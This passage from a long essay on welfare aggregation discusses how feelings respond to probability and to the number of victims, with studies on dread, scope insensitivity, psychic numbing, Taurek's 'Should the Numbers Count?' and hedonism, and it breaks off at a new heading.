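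The same algebra explains the forecasts in Experiment 2. The students predicted about 26 points of elation and 29 of disappointment. These nearly cancel, leaving a win about 45 points better than a loss, so raising the chance of winning by 60 percentage points is worth 0.6 × 45 = 27 points. The actual winners and losers were about 73 points apart, and their ratings showed no clear sign of surprise, so nearly all of that difference counts toward the value of a higher chance of winning.

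People also seem to weight feelings by probability when they choose. Mellers and colleagues asked the 47 participants to choose between pairs of gambles. Their choices had a correlation of .89 with a rule of picking the gamble with the better probability-weighted average feeling, but only .20 with a rule of avoiding the worst possible feeling.

### Hope during a series of gambles

Researchers can separate hope from surprise by having people rate their happiness throughout a game. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people in a brain scanner choose 150 times between a sure amount and a gamble. Every two or three rounds, they rated how happy they were at that moment. On average, they began with £20 and finished with £28.51, but their happiness did not increase (it was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at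 the end).

The researchers could explain the ups and downs much better with expectations. In their model, happiness depends on three things from each recent round:

happiness now = w₀ + Σ γᵏ (w₁ × sure amount + w₂ × expected value + w₃ × surprise)

Here k is the number of rounds since the event, and surprise is the amount received minus the expected value of the gamble. The "forgetting factor" γ averaged 0.61, so a payment five rounds ago had about 8 percent (0.61⁵) of its original effect.

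A gamble with an even chance of 2 pounds or nothing has an expected value of 1 pound. The surprise is +1 for a winner and −1 for a loser, so it averages zero. If people know the odds, the average effect on happiness over many gambles is therefore w₂ × expected value. Probability still affects the total through the expected value, even though each rating responds strongly to surprise.

In this model, good odds raise happiness while a person waits, then reduce the pleasure of winning. In a further experiment with 21 people, the screen hid about half the outcomes. Expectations raised happiness even in rounds where participants never learned the result, so they were apparently enjoying the prospect itself. This is the clearest evidence here for the term B(p).

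Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a short version on their phones. A preregistered replication from 2021, listed in FORRT's online register, mostly confirmed the results. In a later learning task, Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, varied the size and probability of rewards independently. Happiness followed surprises about probability but not size. The players had to learn the probabilities to do well, so they had good reason to pay attention to them.

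An aggregator should expect surprise to matter more to someone who keeps track of the odds, such as a commuter waiting for an unreliable train, than to someone who heard them once. It could measure W and L separately for the two cases, but it would have no reason to change the weights in either.

### Fear that ignores the odds

People often respond to frightening risks as though the chance hardly mattered, a tendency the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called "probability neglect" in a 2002 article. In the best-known example, from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), people imagined an experiment that might end in a short, painful electric shock and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports that the median answer was 7 dollars for a 1 percent chance of a shock and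 10 dollars for a 99 percent chance. When the threat was losing 20 dollars, people would pay about 18 times as much to avoid the higher chance as the lower one.

If people paid in proportion to the chance of a shock, paying 7 dollars to avoid a 1 percent chance would mean they would pay 700 dollars to avoid a certain shock. Their answer for a 99 percent chance would put that figure at about 10 dollars, so they can't have been paying in proportion to the chance.

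Sunstein and Zeckhauser found something similar when they asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one risk, with either a plain or a gruesome description of the cancer. Dividing the average payment by the risk gives the implied value of preventing one case.

| Description | Risk removed | Average payment | Implied value of preventing one case |
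|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $24 million |
| Plain | 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $59 million |
| Gruesome | 1 in 100,000 | $250 | $25 million |
| Gruesome | 1 in 1,000,000 | $211 | $211 million |

When the cancer is described gruesomely, preventing one case appears to be worth about eight times as much at the lower risk as at the higher one. The groups were small, some with only 13 or 15 students, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. But the payments make more sense if the students were paying to avoid thinking about something horrible, which would be worth about the same to them at either risk.

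Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, compared emotional and unemotional choices by the same people. Forty students said what they would pay to avoid various side effects of a drug, then chose between drugs with different side effects and between lotteries with matching monetary losses. Someone who would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might choose between a drug with a 15 percent chance of fever and one with a 10 percent chance of insomnia. The expected costs are 3 francs and 2.50, so the second drug is better by that measure. A person who considers only how bad the worst outcome is, not how likely it is, would pick the first.

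The students chose the option with the better expected value 61 percent of the time with money and 49 percent of the time with side effects. Some of this could be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely make the same choice every time. But in a later study, the same researchers recorded what information people looked at and found that people also paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were emotional.

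One of Rottenstreich and Hsee's results did not replicate. In their original experiment with 40 people, 70 percent preferred a kiss from a film star to 50 dollars when either prize had only a 1 percent chance, but only 35 percent did when the prize was certain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47 percent choosing the kiss at a 1 percent chance and 51 percent when it was certain. It did not repeat the experiment with shocks. Strong feelings may therefore make people less sensitive to probability mainly when they are afraid, or the effect may depend on the prize.

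### Is the dread itself a cost?

A payment in a survey can reflect two kinds of emotion. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) distinguish anticipatory emotions, which a person feels now, such as dread of a shock, from anticipated emotions, which she expects to feel later. Anticipatory dread is an experience, like the ticket holder's excitement before the draw, so an aggregator that counts feelings has to count it even when the feared event never comes.

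The AI should count the dread only once, though, and separately from the harm. Suppose a town's water gives each of its 100,000 residents a 1 in 100,000 chance of a painful but curable illness. We would expect about one case. Suppose also that the illness lowers the patient's happiness by 6 points for 5,000 waking hours, a loss of 30,000 point-hours, and that worrying about it lowers each resident's happiness by 2 points for one hour.

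- The illness costs 1 × 30,000 = 30,000 point-hours in expectation.
- The worry costs 100,000 × 2 = 200,000 point-hours.

A filter that cut the risk to a tenth would prevent 27,000 point-hours of illness. If the residents ignored the lower odds and kept worrying as much as before, the 200,000 point-hours of worry would remain. A trusted notice that halved the worrying would save 100,000 point-hours without preventing any illness. With these invented numbers, the notice is the better buy, though the filter may still be worth having if it is cheap.

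Sunstein and Zeckhauser accept that reassurance has real value. They suggest that the sound of police horses at night may calm people better than a squad car does, although the car may be better at catching criminals. Perhaps airport screening reassures passengers too, even if it often fails to find weapons. But they also warn that responses to fear can put people in more danger. Longer security checks can lead travellers to drive instead of fly, and driving is much more dangerous. During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which probably increased their risk of dying.

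One objection to counting dread is that doing so rewards anyone who can spread it. A campaign that frightened the whole town would strengthen the case for the filter, even though the water had not changed. The worry would be real, but an aggregator should count it as a harm caused by the campaign. It should also check whether the filter would end the worry. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite research in which people became more concerned about a tiny risk after discussing it, even when the discussion was mostly trustworthy assurances. Announcing an expensive filter might have the same effect.

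Surveys are a poor way to measure dread. The law students were thinking about cancer because someone had just asked them about it, and most people probably go weeks without thinking about arsenic. To estimate B(p), an aggregator would need reports from ordinary days on how often, how long and how badly people worry.

There is little direct evidence on whether felt dread is as insensitive to the odds as payments are. Pachur and colleagues mention a 1975 experiment in which people's heart rate before an electric shock was the same whether the shock was certain or had a 50 percent chance. That comparison doesn't show how people react to a risk of one in a million. People also differ in how much their feelings change with the odds. *What if I am the one?* measured how worried or excited participants felt about 14 events, with chances from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 million. It calculated how steeply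 each person's feelings changed with the odds and how strong they were at a fixed chance. Both measures helped to predict the person's reactions to health risks. A notice explaining how small a risk is would presumably be most helpful to people whose feelings change steeply with the odds.

### Judging before or after the draw

Chances also raise a question about fairness that we cannot answer from feelings alone. Judging ex ante means working out each person's expected welfare and then combining the results across people. Judging ex post means first combining people's welfare within each possible outcome, then weighting the outcomes by their chances.

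If the aggregator simply adds up welfare and uses one set of probabilities, the order makes no difference:

Σᵢ Σₛ pₛ uᵢₛ = Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ uᵢₛ

*Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the classic argument for a sum of this kind. According to Harsanyi's theorem, if society ranks options by expected social welfare and respects everyone's expected utility, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

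The order matters once we care about equality. Suppose Carla and David both want a prize that gives the winner 4 units of welfare and leaves the other person with 0. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin for such a prize is better than giving it to Carla, although the expected sum is the same. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, uses this case to compare the ways of judging a lottery.

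Suppose we take the square root of each person's welfare before adding, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. We can then compare the coin toss with three alternatives: giving Carla the prize, a safe option that gives each person 1.9, and a shared gamble in which both get 4 or both get 0.

| Option | Expected sum | Ex ante, with square roots | Ex post, with square roots |
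|---|---|---|---|
| Give Carla the prize | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a coin for it | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Give both 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Toss a coin, with both getting 4 or both getting 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

Before the toss, Carla and David each expect 2, so the ex ante rule gives √2 + √2 = 2.83 and ranks the coin toss above 1.9 each. After the toss, one of them has 4 and the other has nothing, whichever way the coin lands. The ex post rule therefore gives √4 + √0 = 2, and ranks the coin toss below 1.9 each and no higher than simply giving Carla the prize.

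Both rules have awkward results. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution will be much worse than before. But if each person's chance of gaining offsets their risk of losing, nobody's expected welfare falls, and the change counts as harmless under the ex ante rule. The ex post rule goes wrong in the last row of the table, where it rejects the shared gamble even though Carla and David both prefer it to 1.9 and it can't make them unequal.

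Fleurbaey's solution is to replace each outcome with the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it. With square roots, an outcome of 4 and 0 is as good as 1 each, because ((√4 + √0) / 2)² = 1. The coin toss for the prize is then worth 1 and ranks below the safe option, which is worth 1.9, while the shared gamble is worth 2 and ranks above it. In practice, the rule makes it hard to judge what happens to one group without knowing how everyone else is doing, including people who have already died.

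Including feelings also changes Diamond's case slightly. The coin toss gives David some hope, and an aggregator should count that hope along with any anxiety the toss causes Carla. If a fair chance matters even to someone who gets no pleasure from having it, its value is not a feeling and will not appear in any report of experience.

### Whose probabilities?

People's own beliefs about probability matter most when they disagree. The ex ante standpoint in welfare economics usually includes the principle that society should respect unanimous preferences, which depend, before the draw, on what each person believes. An ex post judgement depends on how people would fare in each outcome, but it can use the aggregator's own estimate of the chances. *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty* (Hammond, 1981) is an early paper on the conflict between the two. Mongin and Pivato (2018)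 explain that someone can accept both criteria under risk, when the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, when people may have different beliefs.

The coin toss for the prize shows how respecting a unanimous preference can lower total welfare. Suppose Carla is 80 percent sure of heads, which would give her the prize, and David is 80 percent sure of tails, which would give it to him. Each expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 units, so both would give up a certain 2.5 to take part. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the coin. A rule that respects their unanimous preference must still let them take part, even though the toss produces 4 units in total however it lands and the safe option would have produced 5.

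An aggregator should still take account of what people believe. A farmer may know much better than a ministry how likely her field is to flood, and the ministry should revise its estimate when she shares her evidence. Fleurbaey allows for this, since the probabilities in his model are the evaluator's best estimate and may already reflect other people's beliefs. But the ministry should then use the revised estimate for everyone the flood would affect.

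Beliefs also help predict feelings. Someone who wrongly thinks she is almost certain to win will be hopeful beforehand and may be disappointed later, and the true odds would predict neither. In the town with the risky water, residents who believe that one person in a hundred will fall ill may be terrified, and the aggregator should count their fear. But it should still use the true risk of one in 100,000 to work out how many illnesses the filter would prevent.

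## When the magnitude is a number of other people, whose feelings count?

A fire or flood harms its victims and also saddens people who hear about it. Both effects belong in a sum of welfare, but they grow at different rates as the number of victims rises. If each victim loses the same amount, doubling the number of victims doubles their total loss, while people reading the news may be hardly any sadder. An aggregator should therefore count the victims, regardless of how readers feel.

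### Five deaths and ten thousand

In 2008 the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James published experiments on how people react to death tolls. They describe the experiments in a later chapter with Noah Forrin, *On the Excessive Rationality of the Emotional Imagination*. Dunn and Ashton-James told some Americans that a forest fire in Spain had killed 5 people and others that it had killed 10,000. Forecasters read a short summary of a newspaper article about the fire and predicted how they would feel after reading the whole article. Experiencers read the article and reported how they felt. The rating scale ran from one to nine, according to an essay on the research, Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* (2015).

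Forecasters who heard about 10,000 deaths expected to be much more upset than forecasters who heard about 5. But people who read an article reporting 10,000 deaths were no more upset than people who read that 5 had died. Dunn and Ashton-James call this "emotional innumeracy".

Each person saw only one death toll, so the forecasters were not reacting to a side-by-side comparison. But the forecasters read a summary, while the other group read the full article. A number stands out more in a summary, which could explain some of the forecasters' sensitivity.

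The second experiment took place just after Hurricane Katrina, when nobody knew how many people had died. The researchers told students at Duke University that the toll was 50, 500, 1,000 or 5,000, and the students' sadness had no relation to the number they heard. Several weeks later, as another hurricane approached, other Duke students predicted how sad they would be if it killed 5 people or 5,000, and those given the higher number expected to be much sadder. This comparison is also imperfect. The forecasters' numbers covered a wider range, and the students who heard about Katrina had presumably seen a lot of news coverage already, so one more figure may not have affected them much.

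In the third experiment, students visited a website that said either 15 or 500 college students had died in the Iraq war. Without pictures, the two numbers made people about equally sad. When the website showed a photograph of each of the dead, people who saw 500 faces were sadder than people who saw 15. (The people in the photographs were alive, according to Nautilus.) Dunn and her co-authors think forecasts come mainly from a mental system that handles abstract facts well, and feelings come mainly from one that responds to concrete images.

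These experiencers were observers of the fire, the hurricane or the war, so their ratings cover only their own moods, whereas a lottery winner's ratings come from the person the event happened to. A reader who expected to feel 8 out of 9 and felt 5 mispredicted his own feelings, but he was still right about the fire if he thought that 10,000 deaths were far worse than 5 deaths. Observers' moods can also change when the death toll does not, as when the photographs changed how sad people were without changing how many had supposedly died.

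### Why observers' feelings level off

The psychologist Paul Slovic calls people's indifference to mass suffering "psychic numbing." In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, first published in 2007, he argues that if every life has equal value, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. People's feelings don't increase in that proportion. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would have risked his life for one suffering man but wrote of nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

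The possible patterns can all be written as

response = X × Nᵇ

where X is the response to one person at risk and N is the number of people at risk. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, discuss four versions. The last column shows how much stronger the response to 10,000 people would be than the response to one, using sample values of b.

| Pattern | Value of b | Response to 10,000 people |
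|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally | 1 | 10,000 times as strong |
| Each further life counts for less | Between 0 and 1, here 0.32 | 19 times as strong |
| Concern shrinks as numbers grow | Below 0, here −0.1 | 0.4 times as strong |
| Large losses threaten the whole group | 1 up to a threshold, then more than 1 | More than 10,000 times as strong, above the threshold |

The value 0.32 is a 1999 estimate of people's sensitivity to deaths in wars. At that value, ten times as many deaths produce only about twice the response.

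One explanation is that people find a proportion easier to judge than a number. Dickert and colleagues describe an experiment in which people thought it more beneficial to save 4,500 refugees from a camp of 11,000 than from a camp of 250,000. Those 4,500 people were 41 percent of the smaller camp and 2 percent of the larger one. One possible defence of this answer is that losing 41 percent of its people might destroy the smaller community. The participants would then be counting an additional harm while still valuing the lives themselves equally.

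Christopher Olivola offers another explanation in the British Academy Review (2010). He and Namika Sagara think people judge a death toll by its rank among other tolls they remember. Suppose someone remembers ten events, with tolls of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 25, 150 and 3,000. A toll of 5 is higher than five of them and a toll of 20 is higher than seven, so 20 seems worse. Tolls of 200 and 2,000 are both higher than nine, so they seem equally bad. Small disasters are much more common than large ones, which would explain why people notice differences between small tolls but miss differences between large ones.

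If this is right, people who have heard about more large disasters should be better at telling them apart. Olivola and Sagara found that sensitivity fell less steeply in India and Indonesia than in Japan and the United States, where large disasters are rarer. An aggregator that relied on observers' reactions would therefore value the same lives differently depending on which country it surveyed.

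*Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) suggests that people may also hold back their feelings because they expect the needs of a large group to be overwhelming or expensive. In the first experiment, 120 students read about either one child or eight children in Darfur, with names, ages and photographs. Students reported less compassion for eight children than for one only if they expected to be asked for a donation. In a second experiment, this drop appeared only among people who were good at controlling their emotions. In a third, it appeared among people told to control their emotions but not among those told to let themselves feel them. Second-by-second ratings suggested that people never felt the stronger emotion.

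This account implies that people can feel less compassion as a way of avoiding a burden. An aggregator would be seriously mistaken to read a low compassion rating as an estimate of the children's need, because the greater need may be what led the observer to feel less.

### Does compassion really fall?

Evidence that people care less about several victims than about one has become much weaker. In a well-known 2005 experiment, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked 120 people about paying to treat either one sick child or eight, with or without details such as a name and a picture. People were most willing to help a single, identified child. In a close repeat with 1,835 Americans, neither the number of children nor the identifying details had a detectable effect on people's distress, their sympathy or how much of an imaginary 5-dollar payment they would donate.

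A 2016 analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results on identified victims and found an average correlation of only .05. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, which reduced the estimate to .002. Cameron and Payne's experiments depend on a drop in compassion from one child to eight, so it would be sensible to repeat them with larger samples before relying on them.

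Despite these failures, people may still respond too little to numbers. In the repeat of Kogut and Ritov's experiment, the drug cost 500,000 dollars whether it would save one child or eight, so the same donation did eight times as much good in the second case. People offered about the same amount in both cases. The large study gives little support to the idea that compassion shrinks as numbers grow, but its results fit the idea that compassion stays the same.

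Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *The More Who Die, the Less We Care* (Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 100,000 mentions of deaths in the *New York Times*, online news and Reddit comments, and found that the language was less negative and less intense when more people had died. But as Bhatia and colleagues point out, software that scores words can't detect what a writer feels, and newspapers have rules about tone. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* found that emotional words became rarer as daily cases and deaths rose, but people may have got used to the pandemic over the same months.

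Observers do respond to numbers in some settings. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, people in Britain read a series of headlines, so they could compare them, and rated those with more victims as more negative. The difference was larger on average for events at home than for events abroad. Observers' sensitivity to numbers therefore depends on things that make no difference to the victims.

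### Paying to save birds

Scope insensitivity means valuing a benefit or harm almost the same no matter how many people, animals or things it affects. Economists know it mainly from contingent valuation, a survey method in which people say what they would pay for something that has no market price.

In the most famous example, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people how much their household would pay to cover ponds of waste oil so that migrating birds would not die in them. Some heard that this would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents per bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest.

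Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch (1992) thought that people answering such questions were buying "moral satisfaction", the good feeling that comes from supporting a worthy cause. They asked residents of the Vancouver area about three causes, each part of the one before: environmental services in general, preparedness for disasters, and equipment and trained staff for rescues. The median offer was 50 dollars in the group asked first about environmental services, 50 in a second group asked first about disaster preparedness, and 25 in a third asked only about rescues. But when the first group divided up their offers, the median was 10 dollars for disaster preparedness and 1 for rescues, so people offered much less for the same rescue service when they were asked about the broader causes first.

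Critics replied that the descriptions were vague, so people may have imagined roughly the same thing in all three cases. The economist Richard Carson defended the method in a 1997 review of more than thirty surveys. He concluded that people offered more for a larger benefit in most of them, and that the failures tended to come from poorly designed surveys. The bird survey, for instance, was conducted with shoppers in malls. It also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so someone who noticed the percentages could reasonably think the differences were small.

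Payments also level off because household budgets are limited. A family that offers 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds would have to offer 8,000 dollars for 200,000 birds if it paid in proportion, and few families could afford that. A second flock may also be worth less to a birdwatcher who already has one to look at.

The two sides now mostly disagree about how much payments should rise. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a large team including Carson told some Americans about a smaller set of environmental injuries and others about a larger set. On average, households would pay $136 to prevent the smaller set and $153 to prevent the larger. Supporters take this as evidence that the survey responds to scope, but an increase of about 12 percent may still be too small. In 2012, the economist Jerry Hausman called the whole method hopeless, and Carson published an opposing assessment.

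A stricter test checks whether the values people give the parts of a programme add up to the value they give the whole. One group says what it would pay for the first part, another says what it would pay for the second part if it already had the first, and so on, because later parts may be worth less. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) applied this test to a programme for cleaning up a river and a lake, using a survey that had passed the usual test of scope. The payments for the parts added up to about three times the payment for the whole. So even when people say they would pay more for a larger benefit, the total can vary greatly with how the benefit is divided.

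Even a perfect survey would measure only how much the birds matter to the people paying, so any loss to the birds themselves would affect the result only as far as people care about it.

### Counting victims, readers and payments

To see how much this matters, suppose a fire kills N people and each of them loses w, the happiness they would have had in the rest of their lives. M people read about the fire, each of whom loses s in sadness and would pay d dollars to have prevented it. An aggregator could measure the harm in three ways:

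- victims and readers: N × w + M × s
- readers only: M × s
- readers' payments: M × d

Let w be a million point-hours, which is about 34 years of waking life at 5 points above neutral. Suppose a million readers each feel one point worse for two hours, so that s is 2, and the death toll does not affect their sadness. Each would pay 20 dollars to prevent a fire that kills 5 people and 22 dollars to prevent one that kills 10,000. These numbers are all invented, and the sum leaves out injuries and the grief of families.

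| What the aggregator counts | 5 deaths | 10,000 deaths | How many times worse the larger fire is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims and readers | 7 million point-hours | 10,002 million point-hours | 1,429 |
| Readers only | 2 million point-hours | 2 million point-hours | 1 |
| Readers' payments | 20 million dollars | 22 million dollars | 1.1 |

An aggregator that counts only readers has no reason to prevent the larger fire rather than the smaller one. If it uses the readers' payments, it would refuse to spend 30 million dollars to prevent the larger fire, even though that is only 3,000 dollars per life.

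Using forecasts instead of experience would not help much. Suppose readers expected to lose 2 point-hours over the smaller fire and 6 over the larger one. By the readers-only total, the larger fire would then be three times as bad, although it killed 2,000 times as many people. In the lottery, choosing between forecasters and winners could decide which set of prizes was better. With the fires, both the forecasters and the experiencers are observers, and neither group's sensitivity can replace the number of victims.

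If only readers' feelings count, the result also depends heavily on publicity. Slovic reports that in 2004, while hundreds of thousands of people in Darfur were being murdered or driven from their homes, the nightly news on the American networks ABC, NBC and CBS spent 18, five and three minutes on the genocide all year. If fewer viewers had heard about the killing, there would have been less sadness, so an aggregator that counted only viewers would have treated the lack of coverage as an improvement.

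Counting victims and readers together also has an awkward consequence. With these numbers, if more than 2.5 million people read about the smaller fire, their sadness would outweigh the loss of all five victims. If a billion people read about a single death, their sadness would count for as much as 2,000 deaths. Readers' sadness should still count, because it is as real as the worry in the town with the risky water. But calmer reporting, like the trusted notice in that town, may reduce it with far fewer resources than it takes to prevent one particular death. If so, the size of the audience isn't a good reason to rescue one person before another.

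An aggregator cannot simply add readers' payments to the victims' losses. If a reader would pay 20 dollars because the victims' lives matter, she is judging a loss that the aggregator has already counted as N × w, so adding her 20 dollars would count part of that loss twice. Her judgement may still be useful to a government that wants to know whether taxpayers would support a fire service. If she also feels miserable for two hours, the sum should include her misery, because it is her own loss and nobody else's entry includes it.

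### Do the numbers have to count?

The philosopher John Taurek rejected the idea that more deaths are automatically worse. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines having a drug that will save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. Dickert and colleagues note that the same reasoning would apply to a choice between one person and fifty.

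Taurek argues that nobody suffers the sum of several people's losses. If five people die, each loses one life, and nobody loses five. Similarly, many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. He also points out that the one person could use the drug to save himself without doing wrong, and he sees no reason why a stranger should be required to favour the five.

Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that someone who saves the larger number can accept that no single person suffers the combined harm. Each person's death matters equally, and more deaths matter more because something terrible happens to more people. The one person may be allowed to save himself because people may give special weight to their own lives, but a stranger has no such reason to favour him.

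Adding up pain over time raises a similar question, since nobody feels the total pain of a twenty-minute toothache at any one moment. Taurek could answer that one person lives through the whole toothache and is worse off for it, while no one lives through five deaths. That difference is real, but it shows only that the sum over people isn't any individual's suffering, which defenders of counting don't need to claim.

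Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm, have used an argument that adds one person at a time. Suppose Ellen and Femi are in one boat and George is in another, and we can reach only one boat.

1. Saving Ellen and Femi is better than saving Ellen alone, because Femi survives and nobody is worse off.
2. Saving Ellen alone is as good as saving George alone.
3. So saving Ellen and Femi is better than saving George alone.

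Taurek would deny the second step. He thinks saving Ellen is better for Ellen, saving George is better for George, and it makes no sense to ask which is better overall. This view has some plausibility. If the two outcomes were exactly equal, also rescuing Ellen's umbrella should settle the matter in her favour, but few people would think it did. Femi's life, however, matters far more than an umbrella. If the rescuer tosses the same coin as before, with the same chances for Ellen and George, it is hard to see how Femi's presence has made any difference to the decision.

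People who didn't yet know which group they would be in would also have a strong reason to reject a coin toss. If one group has one person and the other has fifty, and each of the 51 is equally likely to be in any position, a policy of saving the larger group gives everyone a 98 percent chance of survival, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Taurek allows that agreeing to such a policy in advance could justify saving the larger group. His objection is therefore most troubling when people already know which group they are in and have agreed to nothing, or when one person never had any chance of being in the larger group.

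None of these arguments proves that numbers must count in exact proportion. They could all be satisfied if 10,000 deaths were only slightly worse than 5. Proportion needs the further assumption that saving a person has the same value however many others we save. If V(n) is the value of saving n people and v is the value of saving one, then

V(n) − V(n − 1) = v for every n, and so V(n) = n × v

Someone who rejects counting each death equally has to explain why the 10,000th person matters less than the first. They also have to decide what counts as one disaster. Suppose the badness of a disaster is the square root of the number of deaths. One fire that kills 10,000 people then scores 100, but a hundred fires that each kill 100 people score 10 apiece, or 1,000 in total. The same number of deaths is ten times as bad because it is spread across separate fires. Counting each death equally gives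 10,000 in both cases.

### Diminishing concern and diminishing welfare

This square root is different from the ordinary idea that a person gets less from each extra unit of something. Dickert and colleagues accept that diminishing value can be appropriate for market goods, but object to applying it to humanitarian aid. Someone who has already eaten nine loaves of bread gets less from a tenth than from the first, but feeding nine people in a famine doesn't reduce a tenth person's need for food.

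The difference is in what the curve applies to. If N people have the same income y and each loses x dollars, the total loss is

N × (u(y) − u(y − x))

where u is the happiness a person gets from an income. On the logarithmic curve for income, taking 1,000 dollars from someone who has 10,000 costs her more than ten times as much happiness as taking 100 dollars from her. (The two losses are about 0.105 × b and 0.010 × b, where b here is the slope of that curve.) The curve affects how much each person loses, and the number of people still multiplies the result. Taking a square root of N would reduce the total for a reason that has nothing to do with how any of them feels.

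An aggregator may also have good reasons not to spend in proportion to the number of people affected. The last thousand vaccines may cost much more to deliver than the first thousand, so each dollar spent on them saves fewer people. A large disaster can also make each victim's situation worse. If a fire overwhelms the only hospital in a region, people with treatable burns may die who would have survived a smaller fire, and survivors may lose neighbours who would have helped them rebuild. The total harm then grows faster than the number of people the fire reaches, because w has increased along with N.

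## What do theories of well-being say about forecasts and experience?

When the ticket holder says that winning 1,000 dollars would be far better than winning 100, she may be predicting that she will be much happier just after the draw with the larger prize. If the winners' ratings are accurate and she is like the other winners, that prediction is wrong. But she may instead be thinking of the rent and judging what is worth having. The winners' feelings can't refute this valuation, because it makes no claim about feelings.

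Most forecasters in the experiments were making predictions, because the researchers had asked them how happy they would feel. If a prediction was wrong, an aggregator can't make it right by calling it a valuation. But people sometimes answer a different question from the one they read, as they did in the studies of exams and elections. Someone who says a prize would make her very happy may partly mean that she wants it very much.

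Telling her what winners report can help show whether she wants the larger prize for the thrill or for some other reason. Suppose she learns that winners of the two prizes are almost equally happy, believes it and changes her prediction to match. If she now hardly cares which prize she gets, she wanted the larger one for the thrill. If she would still give up a lot for it, she has some other reason, and we can ask whether it is a good one.

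The case for following the forecaster therefore depends on whether she was predicting an experience or stating how much she values an outcome. An aggregator doesn't need her prediction once it has good reports of the experience itself. Her valuation could still be a reason to depart from those reports, and choosing between them requires a theory of well-being, an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it.

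Valuations can also be mistaken. Kahneman traced his interest in experience to a puzzle he devised in the late 1970s about someone who needs a painful injection every day and never gets used to it. He expected people to offer different amounts of money to cut the number of injections from 20 to 15 and from 10 to 5, although either reduction spares five equally painful injections. They would correct this mistake by noticing that five is the same number in both cases, not by learning exactly how an injection feels.

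### The argument for the experiencer

Someone who wants the aggregator to follow experience could argue like this:

1. How well a person's life goes depends only on how it feels to that person.
2. People's feelings hardly change with magnitude.
3. So extra magnitude hardly affects how well their lives go.

The opening premise is hedonism, which Roger Crisp defines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* as the view that a person's well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. On Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends mainly on its intensity and duration.

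A hedonist should reject the argument anyway, because its premises use "feelings" in different senses. The evidence that feelings hardly change with magnitude is about their intensity at one moment, while a hedonist cares about all the feeling in a life. Suppose a woman whose life is equally pleasant every year dies painlessly in her sleep. If she dies 40 years early, she loses 40 times as much happiness as if she dies one year early, but she doesn't feel the loss in either case. So even if only feelings matter, a loss can be very large without anyone feeling it.

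Critics of hedonism deny that only feelings matter. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life. You might seem to write a great novel or bring about world peace, and you would not know you were on the machine. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and because the machine "limits us to a man-made reality".

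Some people would refuse because others depend on them, which is a moral reason rather than one about their own welfare. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) removes this reason by asking readers to imagine being the last person alive. Many would presumably still refuse. If they are right to refuse, part of a person's welfare depends on what really happens, and ratings of her feelings can't measure that part.

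Hedonists can reply that our dislike of the machine comes from beliefs that are useful but false. People who consciously chase pleasure tend to get less of it, because they can't lose themselves in a book or a game. We may therefore enjoy life more if we believe writing a novel is valuable apart from the pleasure it brings. Crisp considers this the hedonist's best reply, and he thinks philosophers often dismiss hedonism too quickly because of the machine. The reply explains how we could be wrong about the machine, but one could explain away almost any belief about value the same way, including the belief that pleasure is good.

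Losses a person never discovers raise the same question without any strange technology. Suppose a woman saves $50,000 for her niece's education, and her accountant steals either $5,000 or all of it. She dies without finding out. Her feelings are the same in both cases, so a hedonist thinks only the niece is worse off. Someone who thinks welfare depends on getting what we want would say that the woman's life also went worse, and much worse if the accountant stole everything. On that view, the magnitude of the loss affects her welfare even though it doesn't affect her feelings.

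### Haydn and the oyster

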